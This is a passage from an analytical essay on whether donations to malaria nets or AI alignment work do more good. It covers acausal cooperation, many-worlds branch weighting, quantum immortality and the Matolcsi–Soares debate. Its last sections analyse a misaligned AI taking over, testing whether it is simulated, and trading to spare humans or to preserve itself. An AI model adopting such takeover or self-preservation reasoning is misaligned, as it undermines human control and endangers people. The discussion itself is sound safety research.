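The reason for a choice also affects what it is evidence about. If Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it, we expect Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to bandage his left arm rather than his right arm or Anna's. Similarly, a donor who funds a flourishing-focused project because they have grown fond of it gives no evidence that anyone is helping other people's values. To give such evidence, the donor has to act on a reason that people with different values could share.

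Donors can't pick a reason just because it suits them. In Oesterheld's example, a player called Dennis would like the rule to be that everyone except Dennis cooperates. Nobody else has any reason to adopt that rule, and a player called Dana who reasoned the same way would exempt Dana instead.

One reason for doubt is that we mostly learn how people respond to arguments like ECL by watching them respond. The donor's own decision adds one more case, and it may be evidence mainly about people who closely resemble them. People in exactly the donor's position are probably too few to matter much. But there may be a broad class of fairly similar agents, and sharing the donor's values may be part of what makes someone a member. Averaging over these possibilities gives the earlier cautious guess of at least 0.1, where the trade with b = 5 and c = 1 requires 0.2.

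A toy model helps to show what such a guess means. Suppose the share of each group that cooperates depends on a common factor, such as how persuasive the argument is to anybody, and a separate factor for each group, such as how well the argument suits that group's values. If these are independent, and the donor is equally uncertain about each group's own factor, then

w = variance of the common factor ÷ (variance of the common factor + variance of the group factor).

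If the donor's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the common factor and 30 for the group factor, w is 100 ÷ (100 + 900) = 0.1. If the standard deviation for the group factor is 15, w is 0.31. A known difference between the groups does not change w, so even if the donor is certain that flourishing-focused people are 20 points less willing to cooperate, the donor's own choice can still be equally good evidence about both groups.

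### Shared origins

Some people accept ECL in principle but think it should change nothing in practice. For it to change a donor's priorities, three things would have to be true:

- A fair number of the agents correlated with the donor hold other values.
- The donor can find out what those values are and how common each one is, at least well enough to follow useful rules of thumb.
- The donor knows of something to do that serves the resulting compromise better than pursuing their own values would.

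Sceptics mainly doubt that we can find out other agents' values. For two agents' choices to be correlated, they need not only a shared decision theory but also similar evidence and similar ways of processing it, so that they reach the same view about whether they are correlated. Even one person may not reach the same view consistently. Someone might accept the argument for ECL on Monday and reject it on Tuesday because they are in a worse mood or heard it from somebody they dislike.

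When two agents do match this closely, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as similar genes, experiences or brain design. Biologists similarly infer that two animals that look and behave exactly alike are probably related, since convergent evolution rarely produces such a close match. Likewise, your choice after lunch is probably more correlated with your own choice before lunch than with that of a random believer in ECL from another galaxy.

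The genes and experiences that make people decide alike also shape what they value, so most of the agents correlated with a donor will share the donor's values. Agents who decide like the donor despite having different values are very unusual, and their values would be extremely hard to predict. Knowing what believers in ECL value on average doesn't help much, because those correlated with this donor may not be typical.

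On this view, donors should leave their priorities alone until somebody finds good evidence about these values, since a wrong guess wastes money. Take the trade with b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.3, and suppose only half of the attempts to help another group's values succeed. The other group presumably guesses as badly as the donor does, so the expected return falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and cooperation no longer pays. (The person who set out this case in 2023 has since said that parts of it needed more justification.)

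The lunch example doesn't show that w is low, because a random stranger from another galaxy would lose that bet even if they had exactly the donor's values. To estimate w, we would have to compare strangers who share the donor's values with strangers who don't. Fragile correlations don't make w low by themselves either. If a bad mood can break the correlation, it does so in both groups, and the ratio between them can stay the same.

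A common origin doesn't guarantee common values, as Yudkowsky and Tomasik show. Flourishing-focused and suffering-focused donors belong to the same species, have often read the same papers, and can ask each other what they want. The argument from shared origins is much stronger against trying to help aliens, and stronger still against trying to help distant misaligned AI systems, whose minds and circumstances probably differ even more from ours.

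This suggests using a different w for each group. Oesterheld calculates that if another agent cooperates with probability 0.8 when you do and 0.2 when you don't, a favour has to be worth more than 5/3 of what the giver gives up, and that this threshold rises as the correlation weakens. He wonders whether this would lead cooperators to form clusters. Suppose w is 0.4 for human values that differ from the donor's and 0.05 for alien ones. If the donor gives up 1 unit per favour, trading with the humans for a benefit of 3 returns 1.2 units, while trading with the aliens for a benefit of 10 returns only 0.5.

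### Whether a general commitment would help

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, is also sceptical that ECL should guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, which would make w low.

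One reason w might be low is that agents with different values rarely face the same choice. Supporters of ECL can answer that nearly everyone faces one very general choice, whether to commit to the shared compromise. Agents everywhere are in a similar position when they make it, so w might be high for the commitment even if it is close to zero for any particular grant.

But intending to help other values later doesn't ensure that one will. Suppose the donor makes this commitment today and, a year from now, can fund a project that is much better for other values than for their own. When they make that new decision, they will know what they value and what they would give up by funding the project, so their choice will be evidence about agents in a similarly specific position, not about everyone who once considered the general commitment.

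The donor could try to influence their future self in cruder ways, such as spending more time among people with other values. This might achieve much less than the original commitment, and it would be hard to undo if they later decided that ECL was a mistake. The more the method depends on details of the donor's life, the fewer agents elsewhere have an equivalent choice.

Oesterheld prefers decision theories that avoid this problem by being updateless, which means sticking to the earlier plan, as the agents in the cake example would have to. The standard example is a reliable predictor who tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

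0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

After the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway.

A donor could apply this to values by asking what rule they would have agreed to before knowing their own values. If both sets of values were equally likely, giving up 1 unit to provide 5 would look like an excellent rule, and w would effectively be 1.

DiGiovanni rejects this kind of reasoning. He asks why a later self would honour such a commitment once it no longer serves that self's aims, and he sees no independent reason for consistency over time to override what one wants now. He also questions whether people should think of themselves as an algorithm, and not just as the particular physical person making the choice. He says his case against ECL basically holds up, although he considers other questions more important.

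This dispute is separate from the one between EDT and CDT, so accepting EDT doesn't commit a donor to a high w. Someone who thinks each decision should reflect what they now know and want has little reason to expect much from the general commitment.

### Correlations that nobody can check

It is also unclear whether w has a true value. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each can read the other's code, but neither can work out in advance what the other will do. The first program detects that their code is similar and predicts that they will make the same choice. This amounts to two predictions, one for each of its options, and only one can be tested. If the first program cooperates, it can't observe what the second would have done if the first had defected.

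No proof or calculation can show who was right about a choice that nobody made, so mistakes in such predictions are harder to catch than mistakes in ordinary mathematics. Making one is a bit like asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still hold if the second digit of π were 9.

Agents could therefore know the same facts and still disagree about their correlations. Say Alice is thinking of publicly committing to cooperate on certain terms. Based on her rules of thumb, she expects Bob to react badly, so she doesn't commit, although Bob's rules of thumb suggest that he would have cooperated in return. They have missed a good deal, and neither has seen any evidence of a mistake.

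One careful donor might put w at 0.1 and another at 0.3, and they might never agree, even though the difference determines whether they should cooperate when b = 5 and c = 1. A donor also has to consider what people in the other group believe. If those people are sure to put w at 0.1, they won't cooperate on these terms whatever the donor does, so the donor's own w for this trade should be zero.

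Agents who keep missing good deals will tend to do worse than agents who don't, which may push them towards similar ways of estimating correlations. They could also cooperate occasionally to see what happens, though this might upset arrangements that already work. Both remedies need feedback, which distant agents can't provide. We would have to hope that what we learn from dealing with our neighbours also applies to distant agents.

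Still, a subjective estimate need not be arbitrary. EDT always relies on the decision-maker's own probabilities, and some of these are more sensible than others. Oesterheld thinks a full theory of how to learn from evidence would also determine how correlated our decisions are, although the answer would probably depend on the beliefs we started with.

He gives a similar reason for doubting that the correlations are negative. Suppose you think 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then learn that one of them, chosen at random, does. You would probably raise your estimate slightly, and it would be strange to lower it.

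### What would raise or lower w

The most useful evidence would come from showing the argument for ECL to two groups with different values. If the same wording or example makes both groups more willing to cooperate, the common factor is probably large and w should rise. w should fall if each group is persuaded only by versions written for it.

However, such a study would partly remove the effect it was designed to measure, because after watching a thousand people decide, the donor would learn very little more from their own decision. Oesterheld similarly argues that superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth because we usually have better evidence about what they will do.

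A good argument for updatelessness would also raise w, because it would let donors rely on the general commitment. Evidence that people's values strongly affect how they reason about decisions would lower w, as would evidence that people accept ECL mainly when it favours projects they already liked.

### What w does to R

We can now replace the guess behind the earlier factor of five, which lowered R from 550 to 114. In that example, 10,000 distant agents shared the donor's concern about suffering, and we can suppose that 1,000 of them also shared the donor's picture of a good future. With an r of 0.01, those 1,000 correspond to 10 others joining in, whether the donor works against suffering or towards that future. The remaining 9,000 correspond to another 90w others, but only if the donor works against suffering. ECL therefore multiplies the relative value of working against suffering by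 (10 + 90w) ÷ 10, or 1 + 9w.

As before, suppose this multiplier applies to preventing present deaths and suffering but not to the value of future generations. Then:

R = 4.4 + 545.6 ÷ (1 + 9w).

| w | Multiplier | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 59 |
| 0.44 | 5 | 114 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 152 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 292 |
| 0 | 1 | 550 |

The earlier factor of five corresponds to a w of 0.44, well above the cautious guess of 0.1. Alignment work stays far ahead even at w = 1. This donor already cares about both suffering and a good future, so working on either isn't a sacrifice and even a small w has some effect. Trades that require a sacrifice aren't worthwhile if w is below c ÷ b.

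A lower w also weakens the argument that ECL raises R by making work on AI cooperation more valuable. If w were half the figure used to estimate R at 1,050, and the extra value were proportional to w, R would be about 800. As w approaches zero, both effects disappear and this donor's R returns to 550. For a donor who counts only the lives of people who already exist, R is 4.4 at every value of w.

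## Whether surviving branches make alignment work matter less

Correlated agents could exist in any large enough universe, but two other arguments for preferring bed nets depend on the many-worlds interpretation or something very like it. The first is that extinction here would be less bad than it seems, because humanity survives in other branches. The second is that nearly all branches may reach the same outcome whatever anyone does, in which case money spent on alignment is wasted.

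### A 10% risk in one world and in many

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. If there is only one world, the expected loss is 800 million lives. If there are many branches, everyone dies in branches with a total weight of 0.1, and a donor who adds up lives by branch weight gets the same answer:

0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million.

Alignment work that cuts the risk to 9.99% saves 800,000 lives on either calculation. The lives that nets save are counted the same way, so R is still 4.4.

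A calculation for a single world with a 90% chance of survival already gives full credit for that 90%, so a donor who discounts the loss from extinction further because other branches survive is counting those branches twice. The further discount can seem justified because the surviving branches are real, whereas a 90% chance of survival in a single world may come to nothing. Someone in a dying branch might take comfort from the others, but the donor has to choose while all the branches still lie ahead.

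If value adds up by branch weight, it also makes no difference how likely the donor thinks many-worlds is, because the weights add up to 1 and the stakes are the same as in a single world. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding doubts the argument that, because many-worlds implies far more sentient beings than a single world, it should perhaps dominate our decisions even if we give it little credence.

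### Whether thin branches should count for less

All of this assumes that a branch with a tenth of the weight matters a tenth as much. The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends this in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*. She advises people to care about their future branches in proportion to weight, rather than to expect one result of a quantum measurement and not the others, since every possible result happens in some branch.

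The philosopher Huw Price objects in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) that this rule lacks a justification. In ordinary life, we can discount an unlikely misfortune because it will probably never happen. In many-worlds it does happen, and pain in a low-weight branch is still real. Price thinks the choice resembles dividing goods among several people, all of whom exist.

*One world versus many* (Kent 2013) describes weights that shouldn't matter to anyone. Advanced beings run simulated universes that split in two, and they write a number in the sky of each new universe. The numbers always add up to 1, as probabilities would, but they are just decoration. In another example, the beings run three identical copies of one universe for every copy of the other. A weight of 3/4 for the first universe then seems reasonable, because it contains three times as many people. Physics gives us the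 weights of quantum branches, but it doesn't show which of these examples they resemble.

Counting every branch fully, regardless of its weight, has strange implications, though. Someone could double the value of the universe by measuring the spin of an atom. Branches also have no sharp boundaries, so nobody can say exactly how many there are.

Dropping the weights would not help the case for nets either. Suppose every branch split in two once a year, which is far slower than the real rate. A life 30 years from now would then occur in 2^30 branches and count about a billion times as much as a life today. *Ethics in Many Worlds* points out that adding up value this way could justify sacrifices for long-term good that would seem bizarre in a single world. Alignment work protects the long term, so R would probably rise enormously, unless the long-run effects of nets grew just as fast. Someone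 who cares about the average balance of good and bad rather than the total avoids this result.

The Ignore-Copies view, discussed in *The ethics of copying conscious states*, does seem to make extinction here less bad. On this view, running a second copy of a happy experience adds no happiness, because the number of physical copies isn't well defined. If people in another branch will have the same happy lives that an AI takeover would prevent here, little is lost. But a child who dies of malaria here also survives in some other branch and has the same experiences that nets would have made possible here. Applied to both cases, the view makes both halves of R close to zero and gives no reason to prefer nets.

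### Caring that humanity survives somewhere

A donor can use branch weights for most purposes and still care especially that humanity survives in at least one branch. Similarly, a parent whose three children are in danger wants as many as possible to live, but may also find it uniquely terrible to lose all three.

The donor whose R was 550 might instead care only that humanity's long future happens somewhere. Other branches almost certainly contain such a future already, so alignment work here adds nothing to it. The deaths of people alive today still matter in proportion to branch weight, and R falls to 4.4. Many-worlds therefore lowers R for this donor, as a large space did for the donor who gives less weight to each additional surviving civilisation.

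Kent describes several other attitudes people might take toward their future selves in different branches. If we apply these attitudes to humanity as a whole, with a 5% risk of extinction, they lead to very different conclusions about R.

| What the donor cares about most | Kent's name for it | R |
|---|---|---|
| The average over branches, by weight | Mean utilitarian | 4.4 |
| The best branch | Future self elitist | Undefined if neither cause improves that branch |
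| The worst branch | Price-Rawlsian | Alignment work always wins |
| The middle branch, with half the weight on either side | Median utilitarian | Close to 0 |

The Price-Rawlsian is named partly after John Rawls, the philosopher who gave priority to the worst off. If extinction is the worst outcome, the donor can't remove it from every branch, so the choice depends on Kent's tie-breaking rule, which is based on the weight of the worst branches. Alignment work reduces this weight from 5% to 4.99%, while nets don't change it. The rule therefore favors alignment work, however small the reduction.

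For the median utilitarian, humanity survives in the middle branch either way, and nets save children there. But if the risk were almost exactly 50%, the same small cut in risk could change the middle branch from extinction to survival. One billion dollars would then count as saving all 8 billion people, and R would be 44,000.

Kent thinks it would be dogmatic to call any of these attitudes irrational, since each has a clear motivation and leads to a definite choice in simple cases. He compares the problem to deciding how to provide for one's descendants, where people follow several reasonable rules and nobody can prove that one is right. He also thinks someone could accept the elitist's attitude in many-worlds and reject it in a single world, because the best outcome is sure to be real only in many-worlds. Kent rejects many-worlds as a scientific theory. He aims to show that accepting it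 wouldn't force anyone to weight branches in the standard way.

All but the first of these attitudes break rules that most decision theorists accept. The elitist and the Price-Rawlsian violate continuity, which roughly means that a small enough change in the weights shouldn't reverse a clear preference. The elitist would accept the deaths of nearly everyone in nearly every branch to improve one branch of negligible weight.

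A median utilitarian can plan to avoid a long series of risks and still accept each one as it comes. Kent's example is an offer of money for each second spent in a dangerous radiation field. One more second always looks worthwhile, but an hour doesn't. AI development could present the same problem. If each year of rapid progress carried a 5% risk of extinction, a median utilitarian might accept it every year, because humanity survives that year in the middle branch. But after 20 years humanity would survive in only 36% of branches by weight (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), so the same person would have rejected the 20 years as a package.

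Kent replies that real people's values change over time anyway, so perfect consistency is too much to ask. This may show that these attitudes are coherent, but it gives an altruist little reason to adopt them, since an altruist presumably cares about the people in the 64% of branches, by weight, where everyone dies.

### Splitting the timeline on purpose

Anyone who mainly wants some branch to survive might try to make the branches more different. Some altruists have proposed doing this by basing important decisions on quantum measurements. A foundation could use one to decide whether to invest in an AI company, or a large donor lottery could use one to pick its winner.

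If two branches each have a 50% risk of extinction, the chance that at least one survives is 50% if they share the same fate and 75% if their fates are independent. Using a quantum measurement to decide what colour to paint a house would split the timeline, but it wouldn't raise the chance that at least one branch survives, because the same AI system would presumably kill everyone in both.

But splitting also makes some catastrophes nearly certain. Suppose that either faster or slower AI research would raise the risk of catastrophe to 98%, and the other would eliminate it. Nobody knows which one is dangerous, but it is the same one in every branch.

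| | Choose one policy everywhere | Let a quantum measurement choose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least half the branches, by weight, survive | 51% | 100% |
| Chance that at least half the branches, by weight, are lost | 49% | 98% |
| Expected share lost | 49% | 49% |

This is like switching from betting $100 on red at roulette to betting $50 on red and $50 on black. The player is more certain both to win something and to lose something. If humanity surviving somewhere is good in itself, then humanity dying out somewhere may be equally bad in itself.

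The split may also be unnecessary. When the body makes eggs and sperm, random movements of single molecules affect how it shuffles the parents' DNA, so different branches soon contain different people. With so many branches already, some probably survive without any help. Supporters of splitting can answer that some disasters are hard to avoid by accident. Small random events probably wouldn't have prevented the industrial revolution, for example, and perhaps they wouldn't prevent a misaligned AI either.

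Choosing between the two causes at random also saves fewer lives on average than funding alignment work alone. If the donor with $5,000 tosses a quantum coin, the weighted average is about 2.5 lives saved rather than 4.

The idea is sometimes confused with a better reason for taking chances. If averting a catastrophe requires 500 units of progress, a 1% chance of 501 is better than a guaranteed 409. This is just as true in a single world, and it favours bold alignment projects over safe ones without relying on quantum randomness.

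### Quantum immortality

Quantum immortality is the idea that a person's consciousness always continues in some branch, so each of us should expect to survive any danger. Turchin and Miller (2025) consider someone who believes this and thinks humanity would need extraordinary luck to survive AI. They ask what this person should expect to keep them alive.

*Quantum Immortality*, by Miller and Turchin, presents an online version of the argument that starts with a thought experiment. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of π, which you don't know. Seven quantum coins are flipped during the night, and you die in your sleep unless your guess was right or all seven came up heads.

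Your guess has a 10% chance of being right, and seven heads have a 1 in 128 chance. If you wake up, the probability that you guessed correctly is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 93%.

If you are certain that you will wake up, it seems you should already be 93% confident in your guess before you fall asleep. That is absurd, because π has the same digits in every branch and going to bed gives you no evidence about them.

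In this analogy, the correct guess represents the possibility that alignment is easy, and the seven heads represent a lucky escape. Miller and Turchin see three responses. The believer could stop estimating why they will survive, or accept that they really can predict the digit. Under the third response, which they call a "future anthropic shadow", the believer should expect to see events now that will help them survive later, such as a war over Taiwan that cuts the supply of AI chips.

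They suggest that the likely reason for survival might affect investments and reputations. Shares in an AI company are useful to an investor only if the investor survives, so that reason affects what to buy. Someone who cares about their reputation might also publicly support AI pessimists if they expect survivors to attribute their survival to luck.

A donor who reasoned this way might also lower R. Suppose they start with a 10% chance that alignment is easy and a 1 in 128 chance of a lucky escape if it is hard. They would then estimate the risk of catastrophe at 89%. If being sure they will survive makes them 93% confident that alignment is easy, their estimate drops to 6.5%. If $1 billion of alignment work removes a fixed fraction of the risk, R becomes about 14 times smaller.

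But this calculation leaves out the branches in which the donor dies. An altruist has no reason to ignore those branches, which are where other people most needed help. One commenter on Miller and Turchin's article notes that people who don't mind dying in their sleep if a coin lands tails will accept a long series of such bets for small rewards. In nearly every branch, everyone else will soon find them dead. A donor who counted only surviving branches would also have to do so for children with malaria, each of whom recovers in some branch without a bed net.

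Even a selfish believer in quantum immortality has little reason to worry less about AI risk. Turchin's follow-up, *Quantum immortality and AI risk*, considers scenarios in which AI kills everyone except the observer, who is left in the ruins, or keeps the observer alive as a hostage, perhaps to bargain with aliens. In another, it preserves many people in terrible conditions. These outcomes are worse for someone who expects to live through them.

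It is also unclear whether the idea applies to an AI takeover. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* discusses only idealised cases with no delay between the branching and the observer's awareness of their fate. Its example is vacuum decay, in which a change in the basic state of space would destroy everything without warning. In an AI takeover, many people would probably have time to see what was happening.

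### The malaria argument

The second argument for nets came out of an online dispute in 2024. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed that humans in surviving branches could pay AI systems to spare people in other branches. In the comments, Nate Soares, who also works on AI risk, replied that the survivors would have far too little to offer. If a population fails at alignment, he argued, the branches in which those same people succeed probably have well under 2^−75 of the weight, or about one part in 4 × 10^22. (He wasn't estimating the odds of survival. He picked 75 because, at that weight, the survivors would have to give up their whole universe in exchange for one star.)

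Matolcsi asked why Soares worked on AI safety if he believed this. If surviving branches are so thin, almost no chance event can determine success or failure. Chance also determines who is born, who falls ill and who gets on with their work, so one person's efforts can't make much difference either. By this argument, Soares might do more good by earning money for malaria nets.

To see how the argument works, suppose that 50 years ago, a fraction q of the weight belonged to branches in which a certain researcher would later be born. Suppose also that this person's life's work raises the chance of survival in those branches by d. The surviving branches then have a total weight of at least q × d. If their total weight is no more than 2^−75,

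d ≤ 2^−75 ÷ q.

Even if the researcher is born in only a thousandth of the branches by weight, their life's work can't raise the chance of survival by more than about 2^−65.

Soares agreed that chance could make far more difference over 50 years, because it could replace much of the population, but his claim was about branches that separate much closer to the end. Matolcsi therefore made the same argument for a single year. Someone as important to the field as Soares has perhaps a 0.1% chance each year of dying, becoming seriously ill or ruining their career, and smaller interruptions are common. After a year, a branch at the 90th percentile of luck should contain at least 0.01 more years of this person's work than a typical branch.

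If the average chance of survival is 2^−75, the average in the luckiest tenth of branches can't be more than ten times that, or about 2^−72. So 0.01 years of work can add at most 2^−72 to the chance of survival in those branches, and a whole year can add at most about 2^−65. Matolcsi allows a more generous 2^−62, or about one in 5 quintillion.

### When a tiny effect is still worth having

What the bound implies for R depends on how many people are at stake. For comparison, $100,000 spent on nets saves about 18 lives.

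| Increase in the chance of survival | 8 billion lives at stake | 10^17 lives at stake | 10^30 lives at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−62 | 2 billionths of a life | 0.02 lives | 200 billion lives |
| 2^−87 | 5 × 10^−17 lives | 6 × 10^−10 lives | 6,500 lives |

If a year of alignment work costs $100,000 and achieves the full 2^−62, R is about one in 10 billion for a donor who counts only people alive today, and about 12 billion for one who expects 10^30 future lives. Matolcsi accepts that alignment work could still be worthwhile for the second donor, but thinks malaria work would be the better choice if Soares had put the weight of surviving branches at 2^−100 instead of 2^−75. With that weight, the same reasoning would limit what a year's work could achieve to about 2^−87. Nets would then be better for a donor who expects 10^17 future lives, but for one who expects 10^30, a year of alignment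 work could still save up to 6,500 lives, compared with 18 if the same money were spent on nets.

An R of 12 billion shouldn't reassure anyone much, because it comes from multiplying an effect too small to measure by a population that may never exist. Thorstad's objections apply to every step towards 10^30. Kent notes a similar problem with branch weights. A branch with a weight of 10^−25 and a value of −10^30 lowers the weighted average by 100,000, which could easily outweigh everything else. He thinks that in practice people have to ignore branches below some threshold, without knowing whether their answer is close to the true average.

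Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that the surviving branches must have far more than 2^−75 of the weight. He assumed that the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by at least one in 10 billion if Soares had never existed. A single quantum event around the time of Soares's conception could have determined whether he was born, which means small random events 35 years ago could change the risk by that much.

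He made a similar estimate for the last ten years. Ten such events might be enough to spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so it would reduce the risk by one in 10 trillion, or roughly 2^−43, which is still billions of times larger than 2^−75.

For a donor who counts only the 8 billion people alive now, Greenblatt's assumed effect of one in 10 billion amounts to only 0.8 lives over an entire career. Someone who gave $10,000 a year to nets for 40 years would save about 73. On the earlier assumption that $1 billion cuts risk by 0.01 percentage points, spending the same $400,000 on alignment would reduce the risk by one in 25 million and save 320 lives. This again gives an R of 4.4, but it assumes an effect 400 times the size of Greenblatt's.

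### Not knowing which kind of world this is

Soares's main reply was that Matolcsi had confused two kinds of probability. A 50% chance that humanity solves alignment could mean that it succeeds in half of the branches by weight, or that we don't know how hard alignment is. The facts of computer science may make alignment easy enough that civilisation bumbles its way to a solution in nearly every branch, or so hard that it fails in nearly every branch. Someone who can't tell which is true should say 50%, even though the weight of surviving branches is close to either 0 or 1.

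He also asked why it should matter whether the outcome is determined. In a deterministic universe, people who didn't know whether they would survive would still have reason to try, because their efforts would help determine the result.

These replies don't fully answer Matolcsi, who said he already understood the difference between the two probabilities. His argument depends on chance being able to add or remove about as much work as one person does, not on determinism being discouraging. If alignment requires 500 units of progress and nearly every branch reaches between 100 and 110, one more unit won't help, whether it comes from a hard-working researcher or from good luck. If most branches end up between 495 and 505, one more unit could determine whether a branch survives, but then many branches also survive.

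Soares's better reply was that we should act for the worlds where our choices affect the outcome. He agreed that, in some worlds he considered plausible, the surviving branches have much more than 2^−75 of the weight, counting from today. He guessed, without much confidence, that if Earth is doomed, saving it would take more than 75 well-chosen quantum events. He was more confident that it is too late for people who can already hear the machines coming.

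A donor can put this in numbers. Say they are 90% confident that the outcome is settled, and that in a settled world their work adds at most 2^−62 to the chance of survival. In the other 10% of cases, the same work adds d. The expected effect is

0.9 × 2^−62 + 0.1 × d ≈ 0.1 × d,

provided d isn't itself minuscule. Being 90% sure that the outcome is settled therefore divides the expected effect by ten. To divide it by 2^75, the donor would have to think the chance of an open outcome was below one in 4 × 10^22, and nobody knows enough about AI to be that sure.

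Dividing by ten can still change which cause is better. If the 0.01-point cut in risk is what $1 billion achieves in a world where the outcome is open, R falls from 4.4 to 0.44 for a donor who counts only the living, and nets become the better choice. For the donor whose R was 550, it falls to 55. But if the 0.01 points is already an average over all the worlds the donor considers possible, it includes the worlds where the work achieves nothing, and dividing by ten would count the same doubt twice. Most estimates of alignment work's effect are probably rough averages of this kind.

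### Workers in other worlds

Matolcsi also anticipated the defence that, even if this world's fate is settled, the donor's choice may be correlated with the choices of people who have the same evidence but whose worlds could still go either way. He thought Soares couldn't rely on this while denying that our willingness to spend resources on rescues is correlated with the survivors'. Soares had compared people who claim credit for such a rescue to a small child claiming credit for a strong firefighter's work.

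Suppose the donor somehow knows that this world is settled, but 10% of the correlated donors live in open worlds. Under EDT, choosing alignment work is evidence of useful work in a tenth of those worlds, while choosing nets is evidence of lives saved in nearly all of them. If R is 4.4 in an open world, it is

0.1 × 4.4 = 0.44

for the whole group. This is the same answer as the donor would get from a 10% credence that this world is open. Correlation helps only someone who already knows that their own world is settled, and a real donor doesn't know this. Under CDT, a donor who did know it would have an R close to 0.

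Correlated workers in the same world matter more, because together they may achieve what none of them could alone. Another commenter compared alignment work to voting for this reason. Suppose 10,000 researchers are necessary for success as a group, but losing any one of them makes no difference. If each had an independent 1% chance of dropping out, the chance that all of them would is 10^−20,000. Nearly every branch would therefore succeed, and the branches would hardly differ, even though the researchers' work caused the success.

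Matolcsi's bound applies to changes that chance often makes, such as removing one person from the field, but has little bearing on changes that chance almost never makes, such as removing the whole field. A donor who follows EDT and thinks their choice is evidence about the choices of many others in the field can reasonably ask what all of them achieve together. Counting this combined effect could raise R if the field is near a threshold. However, large sums moving together use up the best opportunities, and the choices of people who give to nets are correlated too.

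### The effect on R

Surviving branches don't change R for donors who add up value by branch weight, whether they count only people alive today (4.4) or future generations as well (550 in the running example). They lower R from 550 to 4.4 for a donor who wants humanity to have a long future in at least one branch and doesn't care how many others have it. The malaria argument lowers R by the donor's credence that the outcome is settled, but only if the estimate of what alignment work achieves left that possibility out. At 90% credence, R falls by a factor of ten, which makes nets the better choice for a donor who counts only people alive today but is still far from enough to do so for one who expects a long future.

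## Trade between worlds where alignment succeeds and worlds where it fails

People in a surviving branch can't reach a branch where a misaligned AI has taken over, but they might still be able to give that AI a reason to leave the humans there alone. If they can, a takeover would kill fewer people than the estimates of R assume, and alignment work would save fewer.

### Paying AIs to spare humans

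The proposal in Matolcsi's 2024 post begins with humanity solving alignment and settling a large part of the universe. Our descendants then spend a small share of what they own on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. In each simulation a misaligned AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next. It earns ten planets in the real universe if it behaves as follows:

- It stops anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise does people no harm.
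- It changes its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
- It makes this change before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

If the AI harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, the simulators stop it, and the most it can then expect is a server to run on.

An AI that takes over the real Earth would face the same choice without knowing that its Earth was real. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible, and therefore as many planets as possible, and let p be the probability it assigns to being in one of these simulations. Sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is simulated and costs it one planet if it isn't, so sparing them is worthwhile when

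10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11.

A 9.1% chance of being simulated is therefore enough. If the AI also thinks the simulators have only a 50% chance of rewarding it, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. Once it has changed its code, it can take the rest of the universe.

The value of p depends on how often civilisations succeed and how many simulations they run. Let S be the weight of branches where alignment succeeds and F the weight of branches where it fails, and suppose each successful civilisation runs n simulations. Then p = nS ÷ (nS + F). If each simulation pays b planets and sparing the real Earth costs c planets, the condition for sparing humans becomes

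n × b × S > c × F.

If alignment succeeds in 10% of branches and fails in 90%, and there is one simulation with a reward of ten planets, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.9, so the offer is just good enough.

An AI would arrive at the same condition if it ignored whether it was simulated and added up planets across all the branches. One simulation that gives it 10 million planets is worth as much to such an AI as a million simulations that give it ten each. Soares concludes that the number of simulations doesn't matter to the argument, and that the proposal is an offer by surviving humans to give planets in exchange for the lives of other humans. This is acausal trade, and a reliable prediction of the AI's behaviour could replace the simulations. Matolcsi agrees about ideal reasoners but would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over may not reason ideally, and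 a high chance of being simulated might influence it more than a large number of planets elsewhere.

Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI that cares only about its own survival. In the simulations, the AI would be sure to survive if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, have a 50% chance if it only spared humans, and have at most a 25% chance if it did neither. An AI that was 99% sure it was simulated, and expected to survive in the real world whatever it did, would put its overall chances of survival at 100%, about 50% and at most about 26% respectively, so it should hand over power. But Greenblatt points out that other simulators could make such an AI rival offers, and Matolcsi now thinks this part of the plan will probably fail.

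### Earlier versions of the idea

The earliest version Matolcsi knows of is a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 to SL4, an online message board. Bostrom later discussed the idea briefly in *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture". This happens when an AI does what simulators would want because it thinks it may be in a simulation.

Soares criticized several versions of this trade in the essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Soares argued that humans with today's technology couldn't build a simulation good enough to fool a superintelligence. They also couldn't get half the universe from an AI by offering its simulated copies less than half, or compensate an AI with resources it had handed over. Soares also rejected plans to threaten simulated AIs with torture, partly because a clever AI would ignore such threats.

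Matolcsi accepts all of this, but he thinks a better version still works. In it, the simulators are distant descendants with far better technology, the AI gives up one planet, and the resources offered in return come from worlds that solved alignment in the normal way. He doesn't regard the offer as a threat, because even an AI that refuses it gets its server. Although he uses the word "bamboozle" in the title of his post, he admits that there is no trick and that people in lucky worlds would be giving up resources to save people in unlucky ones.

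### The price of a star and the cost of delay

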